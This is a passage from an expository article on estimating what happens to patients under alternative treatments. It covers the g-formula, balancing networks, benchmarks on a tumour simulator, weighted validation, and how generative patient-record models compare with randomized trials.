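where the second term counts only for patients who followed the plan. Suppose the outcome model wrongly gives untreated severe patients a 40% risk instead of 50%. The g-formula alone then gives 25%. But the model expected 20 deaths among the 50 untreated severe patients and there were 25. The five extra deaths, each with a weight of 10, add 50 deaths per 1,000 patients and bring the estimate back to 30%. The estimate is right if either model is right. If the hospital hadn't recorded severity, both models would be wrong and the answer would be 23.3% whichever method we used.

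### Networks that weight, balance or simulate

Schulam and Saria built one of the early machine-learning models of this kind, the Counterfactual Gaussian Process. It is a statistical model of curves over time, not a neural network. It models a patient's measurements together with the timing of events and the clinicians' choice of treatment. They report that its risk forecasts don't depend on the treatment policy in the training data, though their test on real intensive-care data was qualitative.

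Marginal structural models, the older statistical method, estimate the weights with simple regressions. Recurrent marginal structural networks (2018) estimate them with recurrent networks, which can use longer histories. G-Net (2021) uses recurrent networks and the g-formula to simulate how patients progress.

The counterfactual recurrent network (2020) and the Causal Transformer (2022) take another approach, called balancing. Both condense the patient's history into a summary h. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series*, give the losses. A classifier G tries to guess the next treatment from the summary, with

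classifier loss = −log G(actual treatment | h)

The counterfactual recurrent network trains its summary to raise this loss, so that treated and untreated patients look alike, while also training it to predict the outcome. The Causal Transformer trains its summary to lower a different quantity,

confusion loss = −(1/d) × Σ log G(treatment j | h)

where the sum runs over all d possible treatments. This is smallest when the classifier gives every treatment the same probability. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) explains that the Causal Transformer reads the patient's measurements, past treatments and past outcomes with three separate transformers.

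In the constructed example, balancing can remove severity, which the forecasts need. Physicians treated 90% of the severely ill and 80% of the mildly ill, so a summary that includes severity helps the classifier predict treatment, and the balancing loss penalizes the network for keeping it. Without severity, the forecasts return to 8.2% and 23.3%. The outcome loss favors keeping severity because it predicts death, so the result depends on how the developers weight the two losses.

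Huang and colleagues removed balancing from both networks to test whether it helps. On simulated tumours, the versions without balancing did about as well when treatment depended weakly on the patient's history and mostly better when it depended strongly, where balancing should have helped most. Balancing also made results vary more between runs. It did not improve results on a dataset that combined real intensive-care records with simulated outcomes.

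### How much rests on simulated tumours

The original papers on recurrent marginal structural networks, the counterfactual recurrent network, G-Net and the Causal Transformer all tested their models on the same tumour simulator. It models a tumour that grows day by day and shrinks when the patient gets chemotherapy or radiotherapy. Because it can simulate the same patient under any treatment plan, researchers know the true outcome of each plan.

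In *Beyond Low Error*, Zmysłowski, Turner and Dubrawski (2026) retrained thirteen published models on this simulator, with the strongest link between tumour size and treatment used in earlier studies. The models forecast tumour volume five days ahead under two kinds of treatment plan. "Sliding" plans give a single dose on one of the five days. In random plans, a coin toss decides each day whether to give each treatment. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the volume at which the simulated patient dies.

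| Method | How it handles past treatment choices | Sliding plans | Random plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal structural model | Weights, from simple regressions | 6.7 | 14.5 |
| Recurrent marginal structural network | Weights, from recurrent networks | 20.1 | 25.4 |
| Counterfactual recurrent network | Balances the summary | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| G-Net | Simulates forward | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Causal Transformer | Balances the summary | 7.1 | 3.3 |
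| Repeat the last volume | Ignores the plan | 5.1 | 12.7 |
| Average volume in the training data | Ignores the plan | 12.5 | 4.6 |

Under sliding plans, repeating the last tumour volume beat ten of the thirteen published models, including all five in the table. The choice of plan accounted for only 5.5% of the variation in tumour volume in that setting, so ignoring it would lose little accuracy. Under random plans, it accounted for 21.5%, and most models beat both methods that ignore the plan.

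Low error on random plans is still weak evidence that a model has learned what treatment does. The 10% of cases with the largest tumours contributed 84% to 94% of the squared error, so the score barely reflects accuracy on the rest. Zmysłowski and colleagues therefore measured how well each model forecast the differences between plans for the same patient. For the smaller half of tumours, twelve of the thirteen models did worse on average than a forecast of no difference between plans.

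The comparison may somewhat understate how well the published models can perform. The researchers reused settings chosen for a weaker link between tumour size and treatment, and they trained some of the networks for less time than the original developers had. Their own network did best under both sets of plans, but they designed it around the simulator's known behaviour, so its success isn't evidence that it would do as well with real patients.

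A more basic limitation is that the simulator assigns treatment according to the tumour's size over the previous 15 days, which is in the record, so treatment never depends on unrecorded reasons. A strong link between size and treatment tests how well models perform when some treatment choices are rare, but not how well they perform when a physician acts on something that nobody wrote down.

Newer models use more refined estimation methods, but their forecasts under alternative treatments can still be checked against the right answers only in simulation. *Deep Doubly Debiased Longitudinal Effect Estimation with ICE G-Computation* (Chen and Gan, 2026) trains a transformer on doubly robust targets to stop errors from passing from one step of the g-formula to the next. *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (2026) extends the approach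 to survival times and tests it on simulated patients with 32 treatment decisions each. *CAETC* (2026) reports large improvements on partly simulated intensive-care data, but on real records the model could be scored only against the outcomes that occurred.

*Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses Synthea, a program that generates artificial patient records. Synthea prescribes blood-pressure drugs to every patient with high blood pressure, so the untreated group came from a second run with the prescriptions switched off. A hospital that treats every severely ill patient has no untreated group in its records and cannot create one this way.

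### Checking a forecast when each patient gets one treatment

A usual-care forecast is easy to check, because every patient in the test data had usual care. A forecast under a treatment plan is harder to check, because it applies to every patient but only some followed the plan. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review in which none of 13 studies of such forecasts had assessed their accuracy.

Checking a forecast only on the patients who followed the plan can make a correct forecast look wrong. Suppose a model gives all 1,000 flagged patients a 30% risk of death without treatment, which is correct for the group. The model doesn't use severity as an input, although the hospital records it. Of the 150 patients who went untreated, 35 died, or 23.3%, so the model appears to overestimate risk by more than a quarter. This happens because the untreated patients were mostly the mildly ill ones. Applying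 the weights from the table gives a death rate of 300 in 1,000, which matches the forecast.

*Prediction under interventions* extends this to plans that last for years. The researchers stop following each patient when the patient departs from the plan. They weight each remaining patient by the inverse of the probability of having followed the plan so far, then compute the usual measures with these weights. For ranking measures such as AUROC, which compare pairs of patients, they weight each pair by the product of the two patients' weights.

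In simulations, the shortcut made a correct model of untreated risk look badly calibrated and better at ranking patients than it was, while the weighted measures were accurate. When the researchers deliberately broke the assumptions, the weighted measures were also wrong, but closer to the truth than the shortcut in 58 of 64 comparisons.

On the liver waiting list, the ratio of observed to forecast risk was 0.98 without a transplant and 1.06 with one, so both forecasts were about right on average. The C-index was 0.75 without a transplant but only 0.56 with one. The forecasts can therefore identify the patients in most danger while they wait but barely distinguish who will do well after surgery, and allocating a liver depends on both kinds of information.

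The weighted check relies on the same records as the model, so it can miss the same errors. In the original example, where nobody recorded severity, 10 of the 100 untreated patients died, so a model would forecast a 10% risk without treatment. Because all 1,000 patients have identical records, the check would give each untreated patient a weight of 10 and count 100 deaths per 1,000. The forecast would match that count exactly, although the true risk is 30%. Researchers need evidence from outside the records to detect this kind of error.

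### Writing an order into a simulated future

Generative models of patient histories seem to offer an easy way to apply the g-formula, because they already produce a patient's next entries one at a time. A researcher can insert a drug order, let the model continue, and compare the result with a run without the drug. Fan and colleagues found 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model, a model that learns how a patient's state changes. Most of the evidence they reviewed was retrospective, limited to one task, or preclinical.

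Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained TWICE, a transformer, on the intensive-care records of 127,332 patients in a Massachusetts health system. To forecast an event, they had the model generate 50 possible futures for the patient and counted how many contained it. In forecasting 19 outcomes under usual care, TWICE did as well as the best of 144 models trained specifically for those outcomes, with an average AUROC of 0.836 against 0.834.

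To simulate a treatment, the researchers write the order into the record at the time clinicians would typically place it, and the model then continues the record with the care it predicts will follow. The simulated plan is therefore "order this now, then usual care". In the comparison run, they forbid the drugs under test throughout the simulated future.

The study specified in advance what a correct model should show, including side effects, no effect from some drugs, and a worsening of the problem with some treatments. The table gives some of the results as changes in the probability of an event.

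| Order | Situation | Event | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | High potassium | Glucose below 70 mg/dL within 6 hours (side effect) | Up | +3.1 points |
| Insulin | High potassium | Potassium below 5.5 mmol/L at the next test | Up | +1.8 points |
| Potassium chloride | High potassium | Potassium below 5.5 mmol/L at the next test | Down | +1.3 points |
| Norepinephrine | Low blood pressure | Adequate blood pressure at the next reading | Up | −1.4 points |

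TWICE reproduced all four side effects that the researchers tested, and pantoprazole, a stomach drug that shouldn't affect these values, changed no probability by more than 0.6 points. But the model also predicts that giving potassium to a patient with too much of it helps almost as much as giving insulin, and that norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, lowers it. Clinicians start norepinephrine when a patient's pressure is low and isn't recovering, so the order is a sign that the patient is doing badly. They rarely order a drug for its side effects, which would explain why the model predicts those correctly.

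Some of the error might come from how often readings are taken. The researchers count only the simulated futures that include the reading, and an order can change how many do. After a low glucose reading, staff repeated the test within an hour in 48% of futures with a dextrose order and 35% of those without. This can't explain all of the error, because lowering a ventilated patient's oxygen supply appeared to improve oxygen levels as much as raising it did, and nearly every future included an oxygen reading.

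The transformer doesn't seem to be the cause of the error, because Lyu and colleagues applied two standard methods to the same records and both also got the direction of the effect wrong. A model based on decision trees, with the treatment as an input, estimated that norepinephrine reduced the chance of adequate blood pressure by 14.7 points, ten times the error of TWICE. Inverse-probability weighting also estimated a reduction, though only 113 stays were suitable for it and its uncertainty range included zero. All three methods rely on records that often lack the reason a treatment was ordered.

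Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) had similar results in *FlatASCEND* when they inserted drugs into the timelines of MIMIC-IV patients. Of ten drug effects, four matched what pharmacology predicts, four were wrong, and two reproduced the circumstances in which clinicians give the drug. Those last two count as successes for a model of patient records but not for a model of drug effects.

One of the model's errors was to predict that insulin raises glucose. When the researchers shuffled the order of each patient's earlier entries, the correctly predicted effect of steroids on glucose halved, but the false effect of insulin hardly changed. The model therefore seems to have learned the false link as a general pattern from the training data, and the patient's own history does little to correct it. Further training that rewarded preferred outputs was meant to improve the model, but afterwards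 it mispredicted all three drug effects it had previously predicted correctly.

### Comparing forecasts with randomized trials

Randomized trials can check a model's simulated treatment effects in a way that records can't, because chance decides who gets the treatment. Lyu and colleagues used TWICE to simulate two trials, including RECOVERY, in which dexamethasone reduced deaths within 28 days among ventilated covid-19 patients (rate ratio 0.64, 95% interval 0.51 to 0.81). The simulation gave a risk ratio of 0.95 (0.88 to 1.04) for death in hospital. If 40 of 100 such patients would die without the drug, about 26 would die with it at the trial's ratio, and 38 at the simulation's.

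The comparison isn't exact. The outcomes differ slightly, the patients come from different periods, and the researchers identified covid-19 from discharge codes because TWICE receives no virus test results. These differences might explain part of the gap, but the model missed most of a large and well-established benefit.

TWICE did match the result of the other trial, ROSE, which found that early use of a muscle-relaxing drug didn't change mortality in severe lung failure. This match is weak evidence for the model, because no order in either simulation, including the stomach drug, moved the forecast risk of death by more than 2.5 points. The model would have matched any trial that found no effect.

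*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a model with different training data. The model, HealthFormer, was trained on 667 kinds of measurement, from blood tests to sleep recordings, from more than 15,000 volunteers in a research cohort. The researchers compared its simulated treatment effects with 41 results from published randomized trials. The direction was right in all 41, and the average simulated effect fell within the trial's 95% interval in 30.

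HealthFormer's measurements were taken at research visits that follow a protocol, whereas measurements in hospital records depend on what a clinician suspects. This may be why it did better, though the two models were also evaluated differently. The volunteers' own physicians still prescribe their drugs, so confounding by indication remains. The direction of an effect is also easier to predict for treatments already known to work, and a trial result with a wide confidence interval is easy to match. The researchers simulated artificial people who resembled each trial's participants on average, so these comparisons test average effects and don't show whether the forecasts are right for individuals.

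To test forecasts for individuals, Lutsker and colleagues used a separate nutrition trial with 200 participants. The model's forecasts of six-month changes in blood tests and body measurements had an average correlation of 0.64 with the actual changes, but that version of the model received glucose readings, food diaries and interim measurements from the six months it was forecasting. The correlation was 0.39 when the model had only the information available at the start, which is all a physician has when choosing a plan.

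Trials can also supply the part of a forecast that records lack. Keogh and van Geloven mention methods that combine treatment effects from trials with untreated risks from observational data, and the same arithmetic works in reverse. Suppose a trial finds that the treatment in the constructed example multiplies the risk of death by 0.24 in severely ill patients and by 0.4 in mildly ill ones. The hospital's treated patients die at rates of 12% and 4%, so their untreated risks are

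severe: 12% / 0.24 = 50%

mild: 4% / 0.4 = 10%

This gives the 30% for the whole group even if the hospital has never left a severely ill patient untreated. If the trial reports only one ratio for everyone, about 0.27, the same calculation gives 45% and 15%. The average is still right, but the estimated risk for severely ill patients is too low. A trial that reports the effect separately for severely ill patients has to leave some of them untreated, and the Pittsburgh pneumonia researchers rejected a trial for much the same reason.
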